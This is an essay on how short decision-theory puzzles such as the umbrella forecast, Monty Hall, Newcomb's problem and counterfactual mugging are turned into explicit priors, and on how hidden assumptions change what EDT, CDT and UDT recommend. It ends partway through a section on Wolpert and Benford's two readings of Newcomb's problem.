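# From a story to a prior: turning decision problems stated in English into explicit probabilities

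## What a decision procedure needs and a story leaves out

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it does not know everything relevant to the choice. Many of its best-known puzzles are short stories. In one, a skilled forecaster has either filled a box or left it empty before the chooser decides whether to take it. In another, experimenters wake a volunteer once or twice, depending on a coin toss, and erase her memory in between. Readers argue about what the person should do, and philosophers use the answers to test rival decision procedures.

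A decision procedure calculates its advice from a probability distribution, which someone has to write down first. The story constrains that distribution but seldom determines it, so two careful readers can apply the same procedure to the same story and get opposite advice.

### An umbrella and a forecast

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* starts with someone planning a long walk who wonders whether to bring an umbrella. An act is something she can do; here, she can take the umbrella or leave it. A state is one complete way the facts included in the formal problem could be; here, the two states are rain and no rain. An outcome is what an act leads to in a state, and its utility is a number representing how strongly she prefers it.

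| | Rain (probability 0.6) | No rain (probability 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Take umbrella | dry but encumbered: 5 | dry but encumbered: 5 |
| Leave umbrella | wet: 0 | dry, hands free: 10 |

The expected utility of an act is the average of its utilities, weighted by the probabilities. Taking the umbrella scores 5. Leaving it scores 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she should take it.

None of these numbers is in the story. The walker would rather not carry an umbrella in the sun and would rather not get wet, but these preferences only rank the outcomes. When the encyclopedia replaces the utilities 5, 0 and 10 with 4, 2 and 8, the ranking stays the same, but leaving the umbrella now has the higher expected utility, 4.4 against 4. The choice also depends on the probability of rain. With the original utilities, leaving the umbrella is better whenever that probability is below one half.

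Suppose next that she hears a radio forecast before she sets out, and that the forecast is right on 80% of wet days and 80% of dry ones. Her prior is the probability distribution her procedure starts from, before it takes account of what she observes in the problem. It now has to cover the weather and the forecast together:

| | Forecast says "rain" | Forecast says "dry" |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.48 | 0.12 |
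| No rain | 0.08 | 0.32 |

If the forecast is "dry", she discards the left-hand column and rescales the rest. This gives her posterior, which is the prior conditioned on what she has observed. The probability of rain is now 0.12 / 0.44, or about 0.27, so leaving the umbrella is worth about 7.3, compared with 5 for taking it.

She could also have decided before hearing the forecast by choosing a policy, which is a rule that assigns an act to every observation she might make. There are four possible policies. Always taking the umbrella is worth 5, and always leaving it is worth 4. Taking it only when the forecast is "rain" is worth 0.56 × 5 + 0.32 × 10 = 6, and doing the reverse is worth 3. The best policy matches the choices she would have made after hearing the forecast.

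That agreement holds for a wide class of problems. In *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?*, AlephNeil points out that someone who forgets nothing and faces only her own choices and chance events can work from posteriors without loss. This can fail when the world also contains something that responds to her policy itself, whether or not she has acted on it yet, and the standard example is a predictor.

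### What each formula requires

Evidential decision theory (EDT), which the philosopher Richard Jeffrey endorsed, picks the act with the highest expected utility conditional on performing it:

EU(a) = Σₛ P(s | a) · U(a, s)

Causal decision theory (CDT) picks the act with the best expected effects. It sums over states k that the act cannot influence, and it holds their probabilities fixed whichever act is under review:

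EU(a) = Σₖ P(k) · U(a, k)

In both formulas P is the agent's probability at the moment of choice, so it already takes in what she has observed. Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed on the web forum LessWrong, scores whole policies and keeps the prior:

EU(π) = Σ_w P(w) · U(w, π)

A world w determines what would happen under every policy π, including what any predictor would do, and U(w, π) is the utility of the result. In *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, McAllister expresses the same idea as a sum of M(f, E) · U(E), where f is the policy, E is a complete history of events, and M(f, E) is the probability of that history if the agent implements f. In his version the policy affects the probability of each history, while in the formula above it affects the utility in each world.

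An exam example in the textbook chapter *Modelling Rational Agents* illustrates the difference between EDT and CDT. A student deciding whether to study draws a table whose states are "will pass" and "won't pass". The table is defective because studying affects whether she passes. It makes not studying look better in either column, since not studying adds some fun. Suppose a pass is worth 8 and the fun 2, and 90% of those who study pass, against 40% of those who don't.

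EDT can use the defective table as it stands. It needs P(pass | study) and P(pass | don't study). If she applies the class's rates to herself, studying scores 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 and not studying scores 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 2 = 5.2.

CDT needs states that her choice does not affect, such as "would pass only by studying", "would pass regardless" and "would fail regardless". If studying causes the gap in pass rates, those states might have probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and CDT again gives 7.2 to studying and 5.2 to not studying. But the same pass rates also fit a class in which studying has no effect, half the students study, and the able ones, who would pass regardless, are more likely to study. Then 65% of the class would pass regardless and 35% would fail regardless, so CDT gives 5.2 to studying and 7.2 to not studying. The scores reverse, with the same percentages in the story, because of a different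 assumption about what produces those percentages. That assumption is not in the story, and EDT's formula does not use it.

EDT in particular requires the agent to assign a probability to her own act, because it uses the conditional probability P(s | a), which is the ratio P(a and s) / P(a). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi objected that someone who is still deliberating should not assign this probability.

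A walker who has heard "dry" needs only one number, the 0.27, to follow EDT or CDT. To follow UDT, she needs all four cells of the prior, including the column for the forecast she did not hear. The extra cells don't change her choice here, because the UDT sum splits into one part for each forecast, and each part depends only on what she does on hearing that forecast. If a predictor rewards her in one branch for what she would do in another, the sum no longer splits, and the prior probability of a branch she knows to be unreal can decide what she does.

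Where the formulas disagree, a reader therefore has to know which one will be used before knowing what to extract from the story. AlephNeil similarly remarks that the ordinary method of updating and then maximising requires one to choose between EDT and CDT "dogmatically" at the outset, just to give it a well-defined problem.

### Demski's footnote

Abram Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) argues for a modified UDT that lets an agent revise some of its probabilities. Demski writes that people who apply UDT to a puzzle generally assume that the agent's prior equals the probabilities the puzzle describes. He corrects this in a note, saying that they perform "some kind of extrapolation" to arrive at a sensible prior.

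Some stories need more changes than others to become a prior. Demski's easy example is Newcomb's problem, where he says one can take the situation at face value and the prior is just a probabilistic version of the English. His hard example is counterfactual mugging, in which a predictor asks for money because a coin has landed tails, and would have paid out on heads to anyone who pays on tails. Taking this story at face value would give tails probability 1, and a UDT agent with that prior has no reason to pay. People who say that UDT pays have given the coin even odds, which leaves out of the prior the agent's knowledge that the coin landed tails.

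Demski notes that an author can remove the ambiguity by stating the prior in the problem. He still calls extrapolation "extremely important and worth studying", and says this is one way to state his essay's main point.

The reason lies in how the agent got the correct prior, a question he raises in the main text. The agent could have been born with it and faced the puzzle immediately, but that is not very realistic. More plausibly, it has lived for a while, learned a fair amount, and has good evidence that it faces the problem described. UDT also requires that nothing else in the agent's prior give it reason to act differently. Demski doubts that this condition holds, for reasons he illustrates with an imaginary Lizard World. The LessWrong wiki's entry on *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, which Demski last edited in May 2026, includes the restriction when it says that UDT works well in "well-defined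 decision problems with high probability in the prior".

### Stipulated, observed, supplied

The probabilities in a finished formal problem come from three sources, which discussions often fail to distinguish. The storyteller stipulates some facts, the agent in the story observes others, and the reader supplies the rest, often without noticing.

A storyteller might put the forecast problem this way: "The radio, which is right four times out of five, says it will stay dry. Should she take her umbrella?" The accuracy is stipulated and the "dry" forecast is observed, but the reader has to supply the chance of rain on an ordinary day, which can reverse the answer. If that chance is 0.6, she should leave the umbrella, as before. If it rains nine days in ten, the probability of rain after a "dry" forecast is 0.18 / 0.26, or about 0.69. Leaving the umbrella is then worth 3.1, and she should take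 it. Another reader might understand "right four times out of five" to mean that four in five "dry" forecasts come true. On that reading, the posterior probability of rain is 0.2 whatever the climate, and she should leave the umbrella.

Mistaking an agent's observation for a stipulation does no harm under EDT or CDT, because both condition on the observation anyway, and conditioning on the same fact twice changes nothing. Under UDT, the mistake can change the policy, as it does in counterfactual mugging when the coin's outcome is treated as a stipulation. A stipulation can also be a fact that the reader is told but the agent does not know. Such a fact may be true, but the agent's prior should not treat it as certain.

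Readers are most likely to overlook a number they have supplied themselves when it seems too natural to need a defence. In the Miners Problem, another case from *Modelling Rational Agents*, ten miners are trapped in shaft A or shaft B as water rises. If you block the right shaft, all ten live; if you block the wrong one, all ten die; and if you block neither, one dies. The only information about their location is that "you don't know" which shaft they are in. That is compatible with being 95% confident that they are in shaft A, but most readers will assume even odds. At even odds, blocking neither shaft saves nine miners, while blocking one saves an expected five. If only the number of lives saved matters, blocking A becomes the better choice once your confidence in A passes 90%.

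Even a story taken at face value leaves out some of what a decision procedure needs. *A Simple Formal Language for Probabilistic Decision Problems* (2024) prints a version of Newcomb's problem beside its translation into code. The code gives the prediction and the choice a uniform distribution each, which the English doesn't mention, and then conditions on the two being equal. These distributions don't affect the result here, because once the code also conditions on a particular choice, any other non-zero probabilities would give the same payoffs. Sometimes the reader supplies structure as well as numbers. *What does Newcomb's Paradox Teach us?* (2009) traces the conflicting answers to two incompatible Bayes nets (diagrams of which quantities depend on which) and argues that the story's wording allows both.

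Backstories, the parts of a story that explain why the agent believes the rest, are hard to classify. Demski's example is the remark that society has watched the predictor for a long time and never known it to err. This could be a way of stipulating that the predictor is accurate, or it could be evidence the agent has seen. If it is evidence, someone still has to specify how the agent gets from that record to a probability. Demski observes that people tend to add such details to help a reluctant listener accept the hypothetical, but he gives them more weight than that.

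UDT also needs a specification of where the agent's own policy affects the world. In the discussion under AlephNeil's post, Vladimir Nesov wrote that whether a slightly different program counts as the agent is "decided 'manually'" before UDT receives the formal problem. Dai replied that he meant the agent to recognise copies and predictions of itself from its source code, though he added that its method for doing so had problems he did not know how to solve. Nesov later marked his own statement as not quite right.

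### Why textbooks begin one step later

Textbook decision theory mostly starts after the story has been turned into a formal problem. According to the textbook chapter *The Decision Matrix*, decision rules are "only defined relative to a formal representation". Its example is a homeowner who asks whether it is worth paying $100 to insure a $100,000 house against fire. The chapter finds two acts, two states and four outcomes in her question, but not the probability of a fire. Judged by expected money alone, the insurance is worth buying only if that probability is above one in a thousand. *Modelling Rational Agents* likewise begins to solve a problem once "we have drawn up a decision matrix" with its probabilities and utilities filled in, and treats what one should believe as a separate question.

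Decision theory has a good reason for leaving the probabilities to the person deciding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes the theory as a minimal account of rationality, which sets aside what it is reasonable to believe in a given situation. Leonard Savage proved that if a person's preferences among acts satisfy certain axioms, they determine a unique probability function that can represent her beliefs. On this view, the probabilities are her own, and a description of her circumstances need not determine them. The encyclopedia gives the example of a mountaineer deciding whether to attempt a summit, who may have excellent weather statistics but must still judge how far they apply to that day.

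This works because the mountaineer is a real person, with beliefs and preferences that a theorist could elicit by offering her bets. The person in a thought experiment has only the beliefs the storyteller wrote down. If the story leaves out a belief, the theorist has nobody to ask, and readers fill in their own.

Some theorists treat formulating the problem as part of their subject. Blume, Easley and Halpern (2009), in *Constructive Decision Theory*, observe that most interesting problems do not come with a set of states or outcomes. They regard both as subjective, like probability and utility, and build a theory in which the basic objects of choice are programs written in a language. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) also treats specifying the states as a subjective task, and describes what goes wrong when someone does it badly. A set that is too small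 makes some acts look worse than another in every state when they are not. For example, a walker who never considers rain will see no point in an umbrella. If the set is too large, she will fail to rule out acts that she could safely have dismissed.

According to a review of *Decision Theory and Rationality* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, one normative use of decision theory is to assess whether an agent has formulated the problem as he should. People do want this from the theory, but the three formulas cannot do it on their own because each takes the formulation as input.

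## Monty Hall: why the host opened that door

EDT, CDT and UDT recommend the same choice in the Monty Hall problem given the same prior, because there is no predictor and the player's choice neither affects nor gives evidence about where the car is. People who disagree about what she should do have therefore either used different priors or miscalculated, and both have happened often.

The best-known version of the problem appeared in Marilyn vos Savant's column in *Parade* magazine in September 1990. A game-show player faces three doors, with a car behind one and goats behind the others, and picks No. 1. The host, "who knows what's behind the doors", then "opens another door, say No. 3, which has a goat", and asks whether she would like No. 2 instead. Vos Savant replied that the player should switch, and gave the first door a one-third chance of hiding the car. The Straight Dope's *On Let's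 Make a Deal you pick door 1* opens with a letter from a reader who quoted this reply as a bad mistake.

The column describes what the host did once, but it does not give his protocol, the rule that determines what an agent sees or hears. He may open a door and offer a switch in every show, or only when it suits him. He knows where the car is, but the column does not specify that he uses this knowledge to avoid revealing it. It also does not explain how he picks a door when both unchosen doors hide goats, or how the producers decide where to put the car.

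Gill (2010) notes in *The Monty Hall Problem is not a Probability Puzzle* that Steve Selvin, the biostatistician who named the problem in 1975, stated his assumptions explicitly. Many later writers treat the same assumptions as implicit in vos Savant's words, and Gill complains that they hardly ever argue for this.

### The chance that switching wins

Suppose the car is equally likely to be behind each door, and the host always opens a door other than the player's, shows a goat and offers the switch. We still need one number, the probability q that he opens Door 3 when the car is behind Door 1, the door the player chose.

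If the car is behind Door 2, he has to open Door 3. If it is behind Door 3, he can't. The probability that he opens Door 3 and the car is behind Door 1 is therefore q/3, the corresponding probability for Door 2 is 1/3, and for Door 3 it is 0. Conditioning on what she has seen gives

P(car behind Door 2 | host opens Door 3) = (1/3) / (1/3 + q/3) = 1 / (1 + q)

If the host tosses a coin when he has a choice, then q = 1/2 and switching wins with probability 2/3. If he always opens the highest-numbered door he can, then q = 1 and the probability is 1/2. If he avoids Door 3 whenever possible, then q = 0, and opening it reveals that the car is behind Door 2.

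Switching is never worse than staying under these assumptions, because 1/(1 + q) cannot fall below 1/2. Overall, switching wins whenever the player's first choice was wrong, which happens two times in three regardless of q. So a player who only wants to know what to do can ignore q. According to Gill, Wikipedia's editors have argued at length over whether this short argument is a complete solution or whether one must calculate the probability given the particular door the host opened. He thinks this is the wrong question, since vos Savant's correspondent asked what to do.

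The action does depend on the other assumptions. The table's middle columns give, for each position of the car, the probability that the host opens Door 3, shows a goat and offers the switch.

| Host's protocol | Car behind 1 | Car behind 2 | Car behind 3 | Switching wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must show a goat; tosses a coin if he has a choice | 1/2 | 1 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Must show a goat; opens Door 3 whenever he can | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
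| Opens Door 2 or Door 3 at random, whatever is behind it | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Opens a door and offers the switch only if she chose rightly | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The player sees the same thing in every row. If the host opens a door at random, seeing a goat is some evidence that she chose the car. He was certain to show a goat if her door had the car, but had only an even chance if it didn't. This 2-to-1 evidence for her door cancels the initial 2-to-1 odds against it. Against the host in the last row, she should stay.

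The probability of the car being behind each door matters too. Suppose the producers put it behind Door 1 half the time and behind each of the others a quarter of the time, and the host opens Door 3 whenever he can. If he opens Door 3, the odds are 2 to 1 in favour of Door 1, so staying wins with probability 2/3. The host still follows the usual rules, always opening a door, showing a goat and offering the switch.

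*Likelihood-based solution to the Monty Hall puzzle and a related 3-prisoner paradox* (2020) agrees with Gill that the hard part is building the model, and recommends a calculation that requires its user to state the assumptions.

### Why conditioning on the open door goes wrong

People who answer 1/2 often reason that the car was equally likely to be behind any door, and since it isn't behind Door 3, the other two are equally likely. This applies conditioning correctly, but to a set of states that is too small.

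In *Updating Probabilities*, Grünwald and Halpern call that set the naive space. In Monty Hall it has three states, one for each position of the car. Their sophisticated space has a state for each possible combination of the car's position and the host's action. When the car is behind Door 1, there are two states, because the host could open either of the other doors. The umbrella problem had a similar table, with a column for each forecast. The numbers in that table came from the radio's accuracy, but vos Savant's wording gives no information for calculating q.

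The three prisoners puzzle shows what is wrong with the naive space. Two of the prisoners a, b and c will die, and a does not know which two. He asks the jailer to name one of the others who will die. If the jailer says "b", naive conditioning lowers a's probability of dying from 2/3 to 1/2. The answer "c" would lower it to 1/2 as well. Prisoner a knows this before he asks, so by this reasoning he could lower his probability of dying to 1/2 without hearing the answer.

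Conditioning in the naive space is nevertheless correct under some protocols. Let U be the set of states in which a message is true. The condition is that the probability of receiving the message is the same in every state in U:

P(message U | w) = P(message U | w′) for all w and w′ in U that have positive probability

If this holds, the shared factor cancels out of Bayes' theorem, leaving the prior restricted to U. Statisticians who work on missing data call this condition coarsening at random, because the message replaces the exact state with a coarser description, and the choice of description carries no further information about the state.

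When the host opens Door 3, the message is that the car is behind Door 1 or Door 2. He is certain to send it if the car is behind Door 2, so the condition requires the same if the car is behind Door 1, which means q = 1. But a host with q = 1 opens Door 2 only when the car is behind Door 3, so naive conditioning gives the wrong answer when he opens Door 2. No protocol makes naive conditioning right whichever door he opens. Grünwald and Halpern prove that naive conditioning is safe under every protocol only if the possible messages never overlap, so that exactly one of them is true in each state.

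Overlapping messages can still meet the condition if the sender picks a question without regard to the true state and then reports the true answer. The host who opens a door at random does this. He chooses the question "is the car behind Door 3?" by flipping a coin and answers it by opening the door, so the naive answer, 1/2, is right for him.

The same failure occurs in an example from *Robust Probability Updating* (van Ommen, Koolen and colleagues, 2015), in which someone rolls a fair die and truthfully announces that the result is in {1, 2, 3, 4}. Most people who know some probability theory would give a 3 the probability 1/4. But suppose the only other possible announcement was {3, 4, 5, 6}, and the speaker tosses a coin to choose between them when both are true. In 6,000 rolls, he will make the first announcement about 3,000 times, and about 500 of those rolls will be 3s, so the probability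 of a 3 is 1/6.

The sophisticated space can be hard to write down. Grünwald and Halpern discuss Judy Benjamin, a soldier lost in a region divided into Blue and Red territory. Each territory has a headquarters area and a second area, and she is initially equally likely to be in any of the four. Headquarters tells her by radio that if she is in Red territory, the odds are 3 to 1 that she is in its headquarters area, and then the radio fails.

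A common shortcut is to adopt the distribution that fits the message and is closest to the old one in relative entropy. This raises the probability that Judy is in Blue territory above one half, and it would have done so for any stated odds other than even. Conditioning in one plausible sophisticated space leaves that probability at one half. But constructing such a space means listing everything headquarters might have said and when it would have said it. Grünwald and Halpern point out that Judy could hardly have known what form the list should take before she heard the message. This is awkward for a procedure such as UDT, whose prior has to cover the possible messages before she receives any.

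### At least one is a boy

Mr Smith has two children, and at least one is a boy. What is the probability that both are boys? Martin Gardner put this question to readers of *Scientific American* in 1959 and gave the answer as 1/3. He later acknowledged that the question was ambiguous and that the answer could also be 1/2, depending on how we learned that at least one child is a boy.

Suppose Mr Smith has two children, and the four combinations of elder and younger child (boy-boy, boy-girl, girl-boy and girl-girl) are equally likely. Someone asks him, "Is at least one of your children a boy?" and he truthfully says yes. He would say yes in three of the four cases, only one of which is boy-boy, so the probability of two boys is 1/3. Naive conditioning is correct here because the question came first and its two possible answers don't overlap.

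Now suppose that nobody asked. Mr Smith picks one of his children at random and says "at least one is a boy" or "at least one is a girl", depending on that child's sex. A father of two boys always mentions a boy, but a father of one boy and one girl does so only half the time. The three cases now have weights 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, so the probability of two boys is 1/2.

More generally, let s be the probability that a father with one child of each sex says "at least one is a boy". The probability of two boys is then

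P(two boys | "at least one is a boy") = 1 / (1 + 2s)

If s = 1, this is 1/3, and if s = 1/2, it is 1/2. If the father mentions a boy only when he has no girl to mention, then s = 0 and his remark makes two boys certain.

These differences can change a decision. Suppose a ticket costs $40 and pays $100 if both of Mr Smith's children are boys. It is worth $50 to someone who thinks he mentioned a child at random, and about $33 to someone who thinks he was answering a question. Only the first person should buy it, although both heard the same sentence and agree about how common boys are.

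Storytellers rarely notice that they have left out s. "At least one of them is a boy" looks like a stipulation about the Smith family, so the reader treats it as the answer to a question asked in advance, which sets s to 1. But if a character in the story learned it from Mr Smith, it is an observation, and the reader needs to know what else Mr Smith might have said.

### Choosing without knowing the protocol

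One way to handle an unknown protocol is to put a prior on it. Gill describes a player who knows nothing about the host and takes the word "say" in "say No. 3" as a sign that the door numbers don't matter. Renumbering the doors would leave her beliefs unchanged, so her probability of winning by switching is 2/3. This holds even if she doesn't think the host tosses a coin, as long as she has no opinion about which way he leans.

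Mistakes are easy to make even in this simple case. Suppose she considers all values of q from 0 to 1 equally likely. Averaging 1/(1 + q) over them gives about 0.69, which is wrong because hosts with a high q open Door 3 more often. Seeing Door 3 open is therefore evidence for a high q, and including that evidence brings the figure back to 2/3. Gill reports that two Wikipedia editors noticed an error about such symmetric priors in a widely cited 1991 paper by Morgan and colleagues, some twenty years after it was published.

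The symmetry argument covers the host's preference between doors. It doesn't establish that he was bound to open one. Suppose she gives probability m to a hostile host, who offers a switch only to players who chose rightly, and otherwise expects the standard one with his coin. The offer itself counts against the hostile host, since he makes it to only one player in three. Allowing for that, switching wins with probability

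2(1 − m) / (3 − 2m)

This equals 2/3 when m = 0 and 1/2 when m = 1/2. If she thought before the show that the host was more likely hostile than not, she should stay. The column doesn't rule this out, and readers who answer "switch" have in effect assumed that m is small.

Gill blames the habit of assuming uniform or normal distributions for real-world disasters, including the miscarriage of justice against the Dutch nurse Lucia de Berk. He prefers to choose the strategy with the best worst-case chance of winning, which requires no prior. If the player picks her first door at random and then switches, she wins with probability 2/3 wherever the producers put the car and however the host chooses between goats. No strategy can guarantee more, because no player can do better than 2/3 when the car is placed at random and the host chooses at random between two goats.

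This guarantee holds only if her first pick is random. If she always starts with her lucky number, 1, and the producers always put the car there, switching loses every time. Gill therefore rewrites the story so that it begins before the show, when she can still choose a policy for the whole game.

His guarantee also assumes that the host must always open a door and show a goat. If the host can decline to offer a switch, the worst case for a player who switches is the hostile host, against whom she never wins. A player who picks at random and never switches wins one time in three, and nobody can guarantee more than that, because the host might never offer a switch. So the worst-case method then recommends staying. The method needs no probabilities for the protocols, but someone still has to choose which protocols to consider, and that choice can reverse the recommendation just as a prior can.

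A player who judges by the worst case may also decide differently before and after an observation. Suppose that the host must show a goat and the car is equally likely to be behind each door, but the player has no idea what q is. After the host opens a door, she can pay $60 for a ticket that pays $100 if the car is behind the other closed door. If she plans in advance to buy the ticket whichever door he opens, her expected profit is about $6.67 for every value of q. But once he opens Door 3, the ticket's expected value is only $50 if q is 1, so judging by the worst case, she would refuse it.

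Grünwald and Halpern (2014), in *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, explain such reversals by imagining a bookie who picks the least favourable distribution from a set. The plan made in advance is the best protection if he has to pick before anyone observes anything, while the calculation made after the observation is best if he can wait for it. The first model seems to fit the ticket example better, because the host's habits do not change after the player sees which door he has opened. If she had a single prior over q, her advance plan would match her later decision, so the reversal could not happen.

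Worst-case reasoning often gives the same numbers as a prior that people would find natural. For Monty Hall with a host who must show a goat, van Ommen and colleagues obtain 1/3 for the player's door and 2/3 for the other. For the die, if one scores predictions by the logarithm of the probability they gave to the true result, the safest response to {1, 2, 3, 4} is to give 1/3 each to 1 and 2, and 1/6 each to 3 and 4, which are also the probabilities for a speaker who tosses a coin. The agreement has limits, because in some games very similar to Monty Hall, two standard ways of scoring predictions lead to different answers.

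### How people respond to different wordings

Psychologists have tested whether a better description leads people to a better answer. Rosetta Code's *Monty Hall problem* reproduces a version by Stefan Krauss and X. T. Wang that states most of the rules vos Savant left out. The host "has to open" one of the two remaining doors, must reveal a goat, and picks at random if both doors have goats. If the car is equally likely to be behind each door, the only correct answer for the probability of winning by switching is 2/3.

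In the first experiment of *The psychology of the Monty Hall problem* (2003), Krauss and Wang went beyond stating the rules and compared a control version with one that included four kinds of help. Kemmann (2024) describes the design in *Replication of Study 1 by Krauss & Wang*. The version with help asked participants to take the host's point of view and told them that he had opened a door with a goat behind it, but not which door. It also led them to consider every arrangement of the prize and to count cases instead of working with probabilities. A justification counted as correct only if it gave the figure 2/3 and derived it comprehensibly. The participants came from German universities, and 3% of the 67 in the control group met this standard, compared with 38% of the 34 who had the help.

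Two of the changes bear directly on the protocol. Someone who imagines being the host has to work out what he would do for each position of the car, which amounts to constructing the sophisticated space. Leaving out the door number makes the problem easier to think about, but it also changes the event on which participants condition, so q drops out and 2/3 is correct however the host breaks ties. The experiment made all four changes at once, so its main comparison cannot separate their effects. Krauss and Wang attribute most of the improvement to the combination of counting cases and changing perspective.

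An online replication in 2018 was much less successful. According to Kemmann, only 19 of its 42 participants passed an attention check and were new to the problem, and none of those 19 gave a correct justification. Eleven of them had received the helpful version. Although this group is small, if each person had a 38% chance of success, all eleven would fail only about once in 200 attempts. The original rate probably does not apply to people recruited and tested this way. The replication also left out the invitation to use sketches, which Kemmann suspects may have mattered.

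Some people answer incorrectly even when they have enough information about the host. *Likelihood neglect bias and the mental simulations approach* reports that people who answer incorrectly know how likely the host's action would be for each position of the car but fail to see what follows from it. Prompting them to simulate the game mentally made correct probabilities considerably more common.

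People can also make the right choice without judging the probabilities correctly. *The Collapsing Choice Theory*, by Stibel, Dror and Ben-Zeev, reports four experiments that increased the number of alternatives. Participants made better choices, apparently because they grouped the alternatives together, but their probability judgments did not change. Gill cites an experiment in which pigeons, with no description of the problem, learned the best strategy by playing repeatedly and seeing the results. Repeated play gave them the success rates that a player who hears the story once has to work out from assumptions about the host.

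## Newcomb's problem: what "a reliable predictor" says about probability

In Newcomb's problem, a predictor takes the place of the game-show host, and EDT and CDT no longer agree. William Newcomb, a physicist, devised the problem in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. A woman faces two boxes. Box A contains $1,000, and Box B contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. She can take only Box B (one-boxing) or take both boxes (two-boxing). Before she arrived, a reliable predictor forecast her choice. The predictor put the million in Box B if it forecast that she would one-box, and otherwise left the box empty. She doesn't know the forecast.

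| | She takes only Box B | She takes both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor forecast one-boxing | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Predictor forecast two-boxing | $0 | $1,000 |

The case for two-boxing is that it pays $1,000 more whatever the predictor predicted. The case for one-boxing is that, with a reliable predictor, people who one-box usually leave with a million dollars and people who two-box usually leave with a thousand. Nozick remarked that almost everyone finds the answer obvious, but they split about evenly over what it is.

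"A reliable predictor" can be translated into several different probability statements, although Demski used Newcomb's problem as an easy example of turning a story into a prior. EDT's advice depends on which statement the reader picks, and CDT's depends on how the reader thinks the choice and the contents of the box are connected.

### What "right 90% of the time" could mean

Suppose the storyteller adds that the predictor is right 90% of the time, and that the woman values money in proportion to its amount. Applying EDT requires the probability that Box B contains the million if she one-boxes, and the probability that it does if she two-boxes.

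Most people get these numbers by reading the 90% as P(forecast | act), the probability that the forecast is correct given what she does. Call this probability a, and assume it is the same for both acts. Then

EU(one-box) = 1,000,000a

EU(two-box) = 1,000 + 1,000,000(1 − a)

One-boxing has the higher expected payoff whenever the predictor's accuracy, a, exceeds 0.5005, so a predictor who is right 51% of the time is accurate enough. At 90% accuracy, the expected payoff is $900,000 for one-boxing and $101,000 for two-boxing.

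But the sentence could also mean that 90% of the forecasts of each kind come true, which is P(act | forecast) rather than P(forecast | act). The radio's accuracy in the umbrella story had the same ambiguity. To get from P(act | forecast) to the numbers EDT needs, we have to know how often the predictor forecasts one-boxing, which the story doesn't include.

Suppose the predictor forecasts one-boxing once in 10,000 games, and each kind of forecast is right 90% of the time. In a million games, it forecasts one-boxing 100 times, and 90 of those people one-box. It forecasts two-boxing for the other 999,900 people, of whom 899,910 two-box and 99,990 one-box and get nothing. So there are 100,080 one-boxers, of whom 90 win the million, and they average about $899 each. Of the 899,920 two-boxers, ten win the million, and with the $1,000 from Box A they average about $1,011 each, so EDT now recommends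 two-boxing.

If b is the proportion of forecasts that are of one-boxing, Bayes' theorem gives

P(million | one-box) = 0.9b / (0.9b + 0.1(1 − b))

P(million | two-box) = 0.1b / (0.1b + 0.9(1 − b))

| How often the predictor forecasts one-boxing | One-boxing is worth | Two-boxing is worth |
|---|---|---|
| Half the time | $900,000 | $101,000 |
| 1 in 100 | $83,333 | $2,121 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $8,929 | $1,111 |
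| 1 in 10,000 | $899 | $1,011 |

When the forecasts split evenly, it doesn't matter which way round we read the 90%. EDT switches to two-boxing once forecasts of either choice become rarer than about 1 in 8,900. If almost every forecast is the same, then what someone chooses is very weak evidence about which forecast she got, and the $1,000 in Box A outweighs that evidence. The title of Isaac Levi's *Newcomb's many problems* (1978), an essay first published in 1975, is apt because one sentence about accuracy fits several problems with different answers.

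The predictor's 90% accuracy does not measure how much better it does than a constant guess. In the population just described, someone who forecast two-boxing every time, without looking at anyone, would be right in 89.992% of cases, so the predictor's skill adds only 0.008 percentage points. A reader could fairly object that nobody would call this predictor reliable, but that objection judges reliability by the improvement over a constant guess rather than by accuracy.

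A better reason to prefer P(forecast | act) is that it can stay fixed while the woman makes up her mind. Suppose she applies P(act | forecast) to herself instead, so that she is 90% likely to one-box if the predictor forecast it and 10% likely if the predictor didn't. Then, whatever she thinks about the forecast, her probability of one-boxing has to lie between 10% and 90%. Once she decides to one-box and is sure that she will, at least one of those percentages is wrong for her, though both might still be accurate for a population. Levi and Spohn's objection to assigning probabilities to one's own acts is especially pressing here.

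Many versions of the story give neither of these conditional probabilities. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems*, a 2025 LessWrong post, quotes a version by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares in which the predictor "has made similar predictions in the past and been correct 99% of the time". Taken literally, this is a success rate over all forecasts combined. Even if the record carries over to the present case, a predictor could reach 99% by always forecasting two-boxing in a population where 99% of people two-box. Box B would then always be empty, so one-boxing would pay nothing and two-boxing would pay $1,000.

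EDT therefore needs two accuracies, one for people who one-box and one for people who two-box. It recommends one-boxing if they add up to more than 1.001. The predictor who always forecasts two-boxing has accuracies of 0 and 1, which add up to 1, just short of the threshold. A storyteller who wants EDT to recommend one-boxing could state both numbers. Most readers assume both equal the single figure they were given, in which case the sum is well above 1.001.

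### Wolpert and Benford's two games

David Wolpert and Gregory Benford, a physicist who had worked with Newcomb, think the trouble goes deeper than a missing number. They argue in *What does Newcomb's Paradox Teach us?* that one-boxers and two-boxers are solving different games. Write y for the woman's choice and g for the forecast. Their joint distribution factors in two ways:

P(y, g) = P(g | y) · P(y)

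P(y, g) = P(y | g) · P(g)

As algebra, these are always equal. Wolpert and Benford get two games out of them by asking who sets each factor.

They call the one-boxer Fearful. Fearful thinks that the predictor sets P(g | y), the accuracy of the forecast, and that the woman sets P(y), the probability of each choice she can make. If the predictor makes the forecast perfectly accurate, the best she can do is to one-box with probability 1 and collect the million.

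They call the two-boxer Realist. Realist thinks that the predictor sets P(g), because the forecast came first, and that the woman sets P(y | g). She doesn't know the forecast, so she has to pick a single distribution h(y) that applies whichever forecast the predictor made. Her best choice is to two-box with probability 1. She then gets $1,000 if the predictor forecast two-boxing and $1,001,000 if the predictor forecast one-boxing, which is the most she can get in each case.

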